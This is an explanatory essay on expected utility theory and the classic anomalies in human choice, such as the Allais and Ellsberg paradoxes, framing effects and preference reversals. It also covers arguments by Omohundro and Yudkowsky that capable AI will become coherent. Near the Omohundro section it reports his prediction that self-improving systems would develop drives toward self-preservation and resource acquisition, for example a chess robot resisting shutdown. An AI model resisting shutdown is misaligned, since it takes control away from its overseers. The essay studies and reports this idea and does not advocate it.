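# Anomalies in human choice and whether more capable AI will be more coherent

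## Expected utility theory and four findings that contradict it

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. Experiments since the 1950s show that people violate its rules in systematic ways, which raises the question of whether a highly capable AI system would too. Much of the theory of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, assumes it would not, because violations waste resources and leave an agent open to exploitation. Some philosophers and economists argue that some violations are reasonable, and some AI researchers suspect that systems become less consistent as they become more capable.

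Economists use "anomaly" to mean a regular pattern of choice that expected utility theory rules out, whether or not the pattern is a mistake. The dispute depends on a short list of rules and four experiments, most of which used imaginary money.

### The theory and its rules

An agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how good the agent finds it. The worth of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

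U = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Someone who assigns a utility of 10 to a bicycle, 6 to a bus pass and 0 to getting nothing should take a 70% chance of the bicycle (expected utility 7) over a guaranteed bus pass (expected utility 6).

Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of expected utility theory in the eighteenth century, in which utility does not rise in proportion to money. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), two psychologists who did much of the experimental work on anomalies, give the textbook example. A person may prefer a sure $800 to an 80% chance of $1,000, although both average $800, because $800 gives that person more than 80% of the utility of $1,000. An agent that values every gamble at its average payoff is risk-neutral, but the theory also allows many other attitudes to risk. Caution about money is therefore not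 an anomaly, since economists use that term for patterns of choice that no utility function fits, whatever attitude to risk it represents.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the formula its modern justification in an appendix they added to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1947. They started from preferences instead of utilities. If an agent's preferences between gambles obey a few axioms, then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, and the converse also holds. The agent need not calculate anything or have heard of utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so anyone checking a set of choices can pick values for two of the utilities and solve for the rest.

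The axioms come in several versions. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) takes its version from a 1952 paper by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage. That version amounts to four rules.

Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. A person choosing between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo violates completeness if they prefer neither and would still prefer neither if the Oslo job paid ten euros more a month. If they had found the jobs equally good, the extra money would have made them prefer Oslo.

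Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must prefer tea to cocoa.

Continuity means, roughly, that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is $20, B is $10 and C is a broken leg, there must be some chance of the broken leg, perhaps one in many millions, at which a gamble between $20 and the broken leg is worth the same as a sure $10. People accept a small risk of injury when they cross a busy road to save $10, though they sometimes deny that any such chance exists.

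Most of the conflicts with the theory involve its independence rule. Under this rule, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which of them the agent prefers. For any options p, q and r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers αp + (1−α)r to αq + (1−α)r. Suppose someone who prefers an apple to an orange must choose between two tickets for a coin toss. Both give an umbrella on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other an orange. That person should choose the apple ticket, because the tickets differ only in which fruit they give on heads.

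Expected utility theory also requires invariance, meaning that a choice must not depend on how the same options are worded, ordered or asked about. This requirement is rarely listed with the others because it is built into the mathematics, which defines an option as a set of outcomes with probabilities, so two descriptions of the same set are the same option. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) compares invariance to looking at two mountains, whose relative height should not seem to reverse when the viewer moves. The rule also covers gambles whose prizes are other gambles. A 50% chance of a ticket that itself wins half the time is the same option as a 25% chance of winning the same prize, so the theory does not allow a preference between them.

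All this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. Savage, a statistician, removed that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with preferences between bets on events, such as rain tomorrow or a certain horse winning, and laid down seven postulates. An agent that satisfies them acts as though it assigned one set of probabilities to the events and maximized expected utility using them. Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two bets pay the same amount when some event occurs, the size of that amount should not affect which bet the agent prefers. For example, if two bets on tomorrow's weather both pay $5 if it snows, raising both payments to $50 should not change the agent's preference. The two rules are similar but mathematically distinct, though Mongin shows that even specialists confused them in the early 1950s.

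### Allais's two choices

In May 1952 the leading decision theorists met in Paris. Most of the Americans, with Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson at their head, defended expected utility. Maurice Allais, a French economist who had trained as an engineer, attacked it, and Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, published the example that now carries his name. He set it in sums of 100 million and 500 million francs, the smaller of which was then worth about $285,000. Later writers usually put it in dollars. A person has to make two separate choices:

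| Choice | Option | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| One | A | $1 million for sure |
| One | B | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Two | C | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing |
| Two | D | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people choose A and then D. A 1% risk of getting nothing seems foolish when they could have a million for certain. But when they will probably get nothing either way, a prize five times as large seems worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

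Now set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $1 million at 1, as the theory allows, and call the utility of $5 million v. Choosing A over B means that

1 > 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × v + 0.01 × 0, which gives v < 1.1.

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 × v > 0.11 × 1, which gives v > 1.1.

No value of v meets both conditions, so no one who maximizes expected utility would choose both A and D. A very cautious person with v = 1.05 would choose A and C, and a bolder person with v = 2 would choose B and D.

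To see why independence gets the blame, invent a ticket L that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. All four options then fall into two parts:

| Option | With 11% probability | With 89% probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | ticket L | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | nothing |
| D | ticket L | nothing |

A and B both give an 89% chance of $1 million. In the remaining 11% of cases, A gives $1 million and B gives ticket L. C and D differ in the same way, except that the shared 89% chance is of getting nothing. Under independence, the shared part cannot affect which option a person prefers, but it does for people who choose A and D.

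Allais sent out a questionnaire later in 1952 and analyzed about a hundred of the replies. He found that 46% violated the theory on this problem, though he published the figure only in 1979. As Mongin points out, Allais had no principled way of choosing his respondents. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky ran a version with smaller sums. They offered 2,400 Israeli shekels for sure against a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the sure sum. Offered a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, 83% chose the larger prize. About 61% made both choices. Kahneman and Tversky had tuned those amounts with some skill, and the other studies of the 1970s mostly found violations in 27% to 42% of their subjects. Roughly, then, a large minority of people violate the theory on a typical version of the problem and a majority do on a well-chosen one.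 Nearly all violators choose A and D rather than B and C, a pattern that carelessness alone is unlikely to produce.

Whether independence is really the rule at fault is a subtler matter than textbooks suggest. The table with ticket L treats a two-stage gamble as identical to the one-stage gamble it multiplies out to, so a person could keep independence and reject that identification. Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment that bears directly on this, with real money for one participant in ten. They put three problems to three groups:

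| Problem | Smaller prize | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | $30 for sure: 78% chose it | 80% chance of $45: 22% |
| Multiplied out | 25% chance of $30: 42% | 20% chance of $45: 58% |
| Two-stage | 74% | 26% |

The two-stage game started with a 75% chance of winning nothing. Players who reached the second stage got either $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose between these before the game began. Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages gives exactly the problem in the middle row, yet people answered almost as they answered the simple problem. When the shared 75% chance of nothing was a separate stage, people ignored it, as independence requires, but they did not ignore it when it was multiplied into the other probabilities. So some of the violations that theorists attribute to independence may be violations of invariance. Most theorists still blame independence,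 and Mongin thinks the most influential reason may be that rival theories are easier to build if two-stage gambles still reduce to simple ones.

### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's subjects knew every probability. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who would later leak the Pentagon Papers, wanted cases in which people do not, and in which Savage's postulates should therefore do their work. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four possible bets on it:

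| Bet on | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Each choice looks sensible by itself, because the person takes the bet whose chances are known. Red makes up 30 of the 90 balls, and black and yellow together make up 60.

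Suppose that such a person has probabilities for the three colors and would rather win $100 than not. Preferring the bet on red to the bet on black means that P(red) > P(black). Preferring the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. In Allais's case no utilities fit the choices, but here no probabilities fit them either, so there is nothing to multiply utilities by.

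These choices violate the sure-thing principle. In each comparison, both bets pay the same amount in the yellow column, $0 in one comparison and $100 in the other, so by the principle that column should not affect the choice. Without it, the last two bets in the table are the same as the first two.

A person who has no information about the mix of black and yellow can easily obey Savage's axioms by treating the two colors as equally likely. Each color then has a probability of one third, and the person is indifferent between betting on red and on black, and between betting on red or yellow and on black or yellow. An extra dollar should be enough to decide either choice. Ellsberg argued that people do not feel this way about vague probabilities, which he called ambiguous. In a simpler version, he used two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in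 an unknown mix. Most people preferred to draw from the known urn whether red or black won, as if both colors were more probable there. Both cannot be more probable there, because the two probabilities must add up to one in each urn.

Ellsberg gave no percentages. He put the problems to colleagues and seminar audiences rather than running ordinary experiments, which also record careless answers. He wanted considered answers, so he let people revise their choices. A minority preferred the ambiguous bets, which violates the principle just as much. He defended both groups as reasonable.

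### Six hundred lives

In a short questionnaire, Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States expected an unusual disease to kill 600 people and had to choose between two programs. One group of 152 students read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose A.

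A second group of 155 read the same story with the programs described in terms of deaths. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose C and 78% chose D.

A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have taken the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other, because the share choosing the sure option fell from 72% to 22%. The two psychologists found the same shift in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

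This breaks invariance and is a more elementary failure than the other two. Allais's and Ellsberg's subjects treated different gambles differently, but any utility function over lives gives A and C the same value, because both leave 200 people alive and 400 dead.

Framing can also cost people money. In the same paper, 150 students made two decisions side by side. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of the students. That combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better whether they win or lose. When 86 other people chose between the two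 combined gambles, all of them chose the better one. A similar pattern appeared with real payoffs.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Psychologists can find out which of two bets a person prefers by asking them to choose one, or by asking for the smallest sum they would accept to give up each bet. If the person answers accurately, this price is the bet's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they find exactly as good as the gamble, so they should set a higher price on the bet they chose.

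Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, suspected that people often would not put the higher price on the bet they chose. They built pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (an average of $3.95), and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (an average of $3.94). Subjects chose a bet from each pair, then saw the bets one at a time and priced them.

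In their first experiment, 127 of the 173 male undergraduates (73%) reversed every time they chose the safe bet, putting a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 83% of the participants never made it. Two more experiments varied the conditions. The percentages in the table are shares of all the pairs that people judged.

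| Experiment | Subjects | Price | Money | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | to sell | imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 66 | to buy | imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 14 | to sell | real | 32.1% | 4.8% |

If people were simply unreliable, the last two columns would roughly match. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which subjects have one true preference and sometimes misreport it, and it could not produce the lopsided figures in any of the three experiments. Selling prices gave the cleaner effect, and they are also the cleaner test, because expected utility theory does permit some reversals between choices and buying prices. (A buyer has already spent the price when the gamble pays out, and so the outcomes differ from those in a straight choice.)

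The third experiment was small and careful. Each of the 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel, made every choice and set every price three times, and was reminded of his earlier answers before the final round. Six reversed whenever they had the opportunity, and five did so sometimes. The experimenters then tried to talk these eleven out of it, and six changed something after a little persuasion. With the rest, the experimenters used a stronger argument. Suppose a student prices the long shot at 500 points and the safe bet at 350, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 500. The student then agrees to swap it for the safe bet, which the experimenter buys back for 350. The student now has no bet and 150 points fewer than he started with, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

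Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump, because the agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up with less than it started with. Three students gave in when they heard this, but two never did. One subject said he had "two different models" for choosing and pricing, and he said of the inconsistency, "I wouldn't change them."

The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the reversals persisted under their controls. They wrote that, taken at face value, the data suggest that no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest choices.

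The reversal alone does not establish that conclusion, because it has two possible explanations. The student's preferences may be intransitive, so that he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to 425 points, and 425 points to the safe bet. Or he may have overpriced the long shot at 500 points, and would take 425 points over it if offered the choice. In that case his choices may be transitive, but his answers violate invariance, because two ways of asking for the same preference gave different results.

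Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two by adding a sum of cash that lay between the two prices and having people choose between it and each bet. About a tenth of the reversals were circles. The rest were conflicts between a price and the same person's choices, and in nearly two thirds of all reversals the only cause was that people overpriced the long shot. That fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 explanation. A person pricing a bet starts from the prize, say $16, and adjusts downward for the poor odds, but not far enough. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point and attends more to the chance of winning.

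The share of reversals that are truly intransitive cycles is disputed. Experiments designed to avoid the pricing problems have still found systematic cycles, and *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) had already shown that people make consistent, predictable intransitive choices under the right conditions. *Preference Reversals* (Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2015) replicated the standard pattern and found that people take longer over the choices that end up in a reversal. It attributes reversals to overpricing combined with noise in how people evaluate bets. On balance, preference reversal is mostly a failure of invariance, with a smaller and less certain failure of transitivity. This limits its use as an example of exploitable preferences, because a money pump requires someone who will trade at the prices they state.

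### A description and a standard

Expected utility theory can describe how people choose or serve as a standard for how they ought to. Tversky and Kahneman observe in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that it began as a standard, a model of an idealized decision maker that grew out of a logical analysis of games of chance. Economists then came to use it to predict real behavior, arguing that people are generally good at pursuing their goals.

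Expected utility theory described people's actual choices badly, and from the late 1970s economists and psychologists built replacements. In the best known, Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, such as what they have now, instead of judging their total wealth. Each extra dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A gamble that pays x with probability p and y with probability q is worth π(p)·v(x) + π(q)·v(y), where v is the value of a gain or loss and π(p) is a decision weight, too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones. These assumptions explain the anomalies fairly directly. Saving 200 people for certain feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people choose the sure option. When the outcomes are described as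 deaths, 400 certain deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so people gamble. The decision weight falls a lot when a probability drops from 100% to 80% but only a little when it drops from 25% to 20%, which produces the pattern in the Allais problems. Kahneman and Tversky presented the theory as an "approximate, incomplete, and simplified description", and did not propose it as a guide to how people should choose.

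Many theorists who gave up expected utility as a description of choice kept it as a standard for rational choice. These positions are consistent, just as people's mistakes in long division are no reason to revise arithmetic. But Allais and Ellsberg did not think they had found mistakes. Mongin shows from the proceedings of the 1952 conference that the dispute there was mainly about what a rational person should do, and that Allais meant his example as an argument about the "rational man", not the "real man". Savage held that a person who understands the problem properly will correct a choice that violates the theory. Researchers later came to treat the paradox as a laboratory result, which did little to settle the dispute.

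Expected utility theory is false as a description of humans, the only intelligent species available for study so far, so people who predict that advanced AI will obey its axioms are relying on it as a standard of rational choice. Their prediction also needs the premise that departures from the standard are defects that training or reflection would remove. That premise is much easier to accept for the framing effect in the 600-lives problem than for the preference for a certain million in Allais's problem.

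### What "coherent" can mean

Writers on AI tend to ask whether a system is coherent, and they use the word for at least three properties. Decision theorists usually mean preference coherence, which is making choices that obey the axioms of expected utility theory, or some named part of them. A system lacks preference coherence if it picks program A when the question mentions lives saved and program D when it mentions deaths.

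Machine-learning researchers sometimes measure a different property, error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. If a language model gets the same sum wrong in the same way a hundred times, its error-incoherence on that sum is zero. If its wrong answers are scattered around the right one, nearly all of its error is incoherent. Goal coherence is how well a system's behavior over time can be described as the pursuit of one goal. An AI agent that runs a shop for a month and steadily works to raise the shop's profits has high goal coherence, while one that drifts into rewriting the product descriptions has less.

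A model can make the same choices every time, or pursue a single goal, and still violate expected utility theory. If a model chose A and D in Allais's problem on every one of a thousand attempts, its choices would be perfectly stable but would violate independence every time. The shopkeeping agent might pursue only profit, yet take a sure $1 million over option B and then prefer D to C. No utility function over profits would describe those choices.

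## The case that capable AI will lose these anomalies

*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts how Allais put his two choice problems to Savage, whose axioms he was attacking, over lunch at the Paris meeting of May 1952. Savage's answers contradicted his own theory. He later decided that one of them was a mistake and changed it. Writers who think capable AI will obey expected utility theory similarly expect a system to get rid of a conflict between its choices if it notices the conflict or keeps incurring losses from it.

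### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage (1972) tells the story in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*. His version kept Allais's probabilities but used prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. Gambles 1 and 2 made up the first choice and Gambles 3 and 4 the second, and Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, the usual pattern. He then pictured a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets that would produce exactly these chances:

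| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Which gamble Savage picks makes no difference on tickets 12 to 100, so he looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where both problems offer the same choice between a gift of $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He preferred the gift, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

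He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total, $2,228.41, seems hardly different. The man then reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, and realizes he was about to make a mistake.

Savage did not think logic alone settled the matter. He wrote that anyone who thinks the problem through and still holds both preferences must abandon or modify the principle, as Bernoulli had abandoned the rule that a gamble is worth its average payoff. Experiments can test whether other people change their minds on hearing his reasoning.

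The ticket table also doesn't show which of Savage's two preferences was the mistake. He could have removed the conflict just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Dietrich and colleagues note that the original wording encourages people to compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, while the table encourages them to compare a 1% chance with no chance. Savage never explained why the second comparison is the correct one. His reasoning shows only that someone who accepts the sure-thing principle cannot keep both preferences.

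As Dietrich and colleagues point out, Kahneman and Tversky held a similar view in 1979. They thought people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them, but often get no opportunity to notice. A machine that can inspect its own workings might get many more opportunities.

### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, predicted that classical economic theory would describe AI much better than it describes people. Steve Omohundro was a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could improve itself. He thought axioms alone made a weak argument, since nobody could promise that a system with a complicated history would obey a particular list of them. He found it stronger to argue that breaking them wastes an agent's resources, so he restated the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning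 anything that uses up an agent's space, time, matter or usable energy and gives it nothing it values in return.

In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) gives circular preferences as his simplest example of a vulnerability. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive round the bay and end up where they started, with less time and fuel. A bookmaker may also be able to offer a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose it money however the roulette wheel spins. As Omohundro understood the general result, an agent is open to such losses unless it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities.

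People have survived with their anomalies intact, so Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave a reason to think machines would be different. He described a male bird that saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of his car, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the habit would have died out, but natural selection acts only on situations that actually arise. Markets have a similar limit. Rivals have a motive to find a trader's irrationalities and take the trader's money, but they create pressure only on the weaknesses they are exploiting now. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would search its own design for every possible vulnerability, including ones no rival had found, and remove those that would not take too many resources to fix.

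This explains how anomalies could persist in people but disappear from machines, although one part is doubtful. Omohundro said that human irrationality always shows up in situations that were uncommon during our evolution. That fits lottery tickets with stated percentages, but it fits poorly with the general choice between a safe gain and a larger risky one, which foragers must have faced constantly.

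An agent can also waste resources when nobody is trying to exploit it. In the Stanford talk, Omohundro considered two programs that share a fixed amount of memory, where the goal is to minimize their total running time. If an extra megabyte would speed up the first program more than the second, the system should move memory to the first until another megabyte would help both equally. He thought the same held for processors, learning time and the sizes of the heart and lungs. A system that values the same resource at different rates in different places loses something every time it runs, so it is under steadier pressure to become coherent than if it lost only to an occasional clever bookmaker.

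Omohundro (2008) said only that self-improving systems will strive to "approximate" rational economic behavior. He also argued that because thinking uses resources, a system should stop examining its own decisions once acting is worth more than further thought, so it may leave some small irrationalities in place. He was describing systems that nobody had yet built, ones with formal models of their own code, hardware and logic.

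The prediction mattered to Omohundro because he thought it implied that such systems would develop drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity, almost whatever their goals were (*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, 2007). A robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible can't win any once it is off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off.

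### Taxi rides and a two-cent switch

Omohundro's argument relied on systems that rewrite themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, gave a version that applies without self-modification. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, he argues that any strong optimization will tend to remove incoherence, whether the optimization comes from the system itself, from training or from dissatisfied programmers.

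He begins with a variant of Omohundro's driving example. An agent in Berkeley prefers San Francisco and pays $50 for a taxi there. In San Francisco it prefers San Jose, and pays another $50. In San Jose it prefers Berkeley, and pays $50 more. It is now back where it started with $150 less, and may go round again. We can tell that staying in Berkeley would have been better without deciding which city the agent ought to like best, as long as it prefers more money to less.

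Yudkowsky adds that circular preferences like these, which he calls "preference reversals", are common in psychology experiments. Psychologists use that term for cases where people choose one option but put a higher price on another, and only about a tenth of those cases turned out to involve circular preferences. The laboratory evidence that people would ride the taxi loop is therefore weaker than he implies.

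His second example is closer to the heart of the dispute, because it tries to put a price on the Allais pattern. It uses these four gambles:

| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| One | $1 million for sure | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Two | 10% chance of $1 million | 9% chance of $5 million |

Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the 9% chance of $5 million in the second. Allais's original problem removes an 89% chance of $1 million that both options share. This common-ratio version, as decision theorists call it, instead divides both chances of winning by ten. Tversky and Kahneman's $30 and $45 problems work the same way but divide by four. The contradiction is much the same as before, since on the same utility scale, taking the sure million implies that $5 million is worth less than about 1.11, while taking the 9% chance implies that it is worth more.

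Now suppose a switch, currently set to A, determines which of the two options in the second choice the agent gets. Someone is about to roll two ten-sided dice, tens digit first, to produce a number from 00 to 99. With the switch at A, the agent wins $1 million on 90 to 99. With the switch at B, it wins $5 million on 91 to 99. The agent prefers B, so it pays a penny to move the switch.

The tens die lands. If it shows anything but 9, the agent has won nothing and the switch no longer matters. If it shows 9, A now means a certain $1 million and B means a 90% chance of $5 million. Those are the options in the first choice, where the agent prefers the certain million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. An agent that never touched the switch does better however the dice fall:

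| Tens digit | Chance | Agent that pays to move the switch | Agent that leaves it at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 90% | nothing, less 1 cent | nothing |
| 9 | 10% | $1 million, less 2 cents | $1 million |

The pennies stand for whatever the agent would pay to get the option it prefers, which could be much more when millions are at stake. The example assumes that the agent considers each offer on its own. An agent that foresaw the second trade might refuse the first, and decision theorists disagree about how much this objection weakens the argument.

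In a later essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky also extends the argument to cases without an exploiter. Robert, a hospital administrator, wants only to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant instead of the machine, he saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more. Setting aside purchases too large for his budget, Robert either behaves as if he put one consistent dollar value on a life, even if he has no such figure in mind, or saves fewer people than he could have with the same money.

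Inconsistent probabilities can also lead an agent to accept a certain loss. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails, and is offered a trade in which it gives up one apple and gets back 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails. It values what it will get back at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, which is more than the one it gives up. It therefore accepts, and loses a fifth of an apple however the coin lands.

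The essay also addresses the most natural defense of Allais's subjects, that certainty has value in itself. Yudkowsky agrees that knowing the future helps people plan, but in his example the gamble takes place a minute later, leaving no time to plan. He also agrees that people may value the feeling of certainty, and that expected utility theory does not account for this. But he argues that a minute of comfort is a poor reason to turn down a 90% chance of $5 million. If an extra $4 million would improve someone's life by at least a ninth as much as the first million, that person should gamble in both choices, and otherwise in neither. His argument relies on a judgment about what is worth caring about, which someone can reject without making a mistake in arithmetic.

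Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. For a real proof, he points to results such as the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald proved, roughly, that any rule for acting on observations either matches what some Bayesian agent would do, starting with probabilities and updating them on evidence, or does worse than some Bayesian rule. Yudkowsky is most impressed that so many theorems with different starting points reach the same conclusion, and that no rival to expected utility has anything like that support.

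### What the argument has to assume

Critics usually compress the argument into three steps. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay from 2023, puts it roughly like this: theorems show that agents who do not maximize expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse by their own lights, sufficiently advanced agents will not choose such strategies, and so they will maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky's own version claims less and has more places where it could fail. It needs four premises:

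1. Violating expected utility theory costs the agent something it values.
2. The agent, its training process or its programmers can see the cost, and a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. Optimization strong and general enough to remove such losses acts on the system.
4. Once the losses that people could spot are gone, the system looks coherent to people.

AI Impacts notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that these arguments apply only to creatures whose own choices can thwart their preferences. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky allows that some inconsistencies may do no damage, and that an advanced agent might never bother to remove them.

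An agent does not need to know any decision theory or want to be rational to notice the loss. Yudkowsky thinks that even an agent that is just a jumble of shifting drives could notice that $150 is gone and nothing else has changed, and treat this as a problem to fix.

The argument depends more on the requirement of strong, general optimization. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons to accept this requirement for any AI powerful enough to threaten human survival. Practical ways of building such a system tend to involve a great deal of optimization, and the system would probably go on to optimize itself. Yudkowsky gave the claim a 75% probability. The exception he had in mind is a system that is powerful because it runs known algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power, and that something prevents from modifying itself or building other agents.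 It is not obvious what "highly optimized" rules out here, because a known algorithm can already be extremely efficient, as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network is.

Yudkowsky also describes an exception that fits today's systems better than the brute-force case does. Some kind of training might produce a very capable agent without removing one particular form of incoherence, which would persist if the agent's self-correction also missed it. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people. To predict human answers to Allais's problem well, the model has to reproduce the anomaly, and nothing at that stage penalizes it for doing so. Later training on tasks with a measurable score would penalize the anomaly only if it lowered the score on some of those tasks.

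The last premise concerns how coherent a system looks to people. Yudkowsky concedes that no physical agent has enough computing power to be perfectly coherent. For example, someone might ask an AI how probable it is that a difficult theorem is true, and then how probable it is that both the theorem and a helpful lemma are true. The lemma may suggest a proof, so the AI may give a higher probability the second time, although two claims can never be more probable together than one of them is alone. Strong systems will keep making mistakes like this, but Yudkowsky expects that people will be unable to predict any large violation of coherence in advance, because the system can also foresee, and remove, any inconsistency simple enough for a person to foresee.

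He grants that some possible minds may escape the argument, and that there may be a better theory of decision that nobody has found, since humans have not been looking for long. He thinks nobody can use this possibility to predict a specific anomaly without knowing the better theory and showing that it leads to something like the taxi loop. But he concludes from it that a plan for building AI safely should not depend on the system becoming coherent, and should not end in catastrophe if some unknown theory turns out to be superior.

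### The view in 2025 and 2026, and what it predicts

Yudkowsky still stands behind the premise about optimization. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński's updated copy of the Arbital page on the forum LessWrong, kept the page's central claim and both supporting reasons in a November 2025 edit. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay also remains a standard reference on the forum. Posts from February and March 2026 link to it, one about the independence axiom and another about an Anthropic paper on incoherence in AI, though a link need not mean agreement. Opponents still argue against the idea. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* disputes a slightly softened form of it, in which superintelligent agents will have coherent preferences "or some approximation thereof".

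In all these forms, the claim is about very powerful agents. Its holders can accept that current language models have many anomalies, and Yudkowsky's text commits them mainly to not imagining future systems as incoherent in some specific, visible way. This makes the claim hard to test on current models. But Yudkowsky describes agents becoming coherent as more optimization acts on them, so the mechanism should already be at work in weaker systems. Stronger models should therefore commit fewer violations than weaker ones, and the difference should be largest for violations that are easy to spot and harmful to keep.

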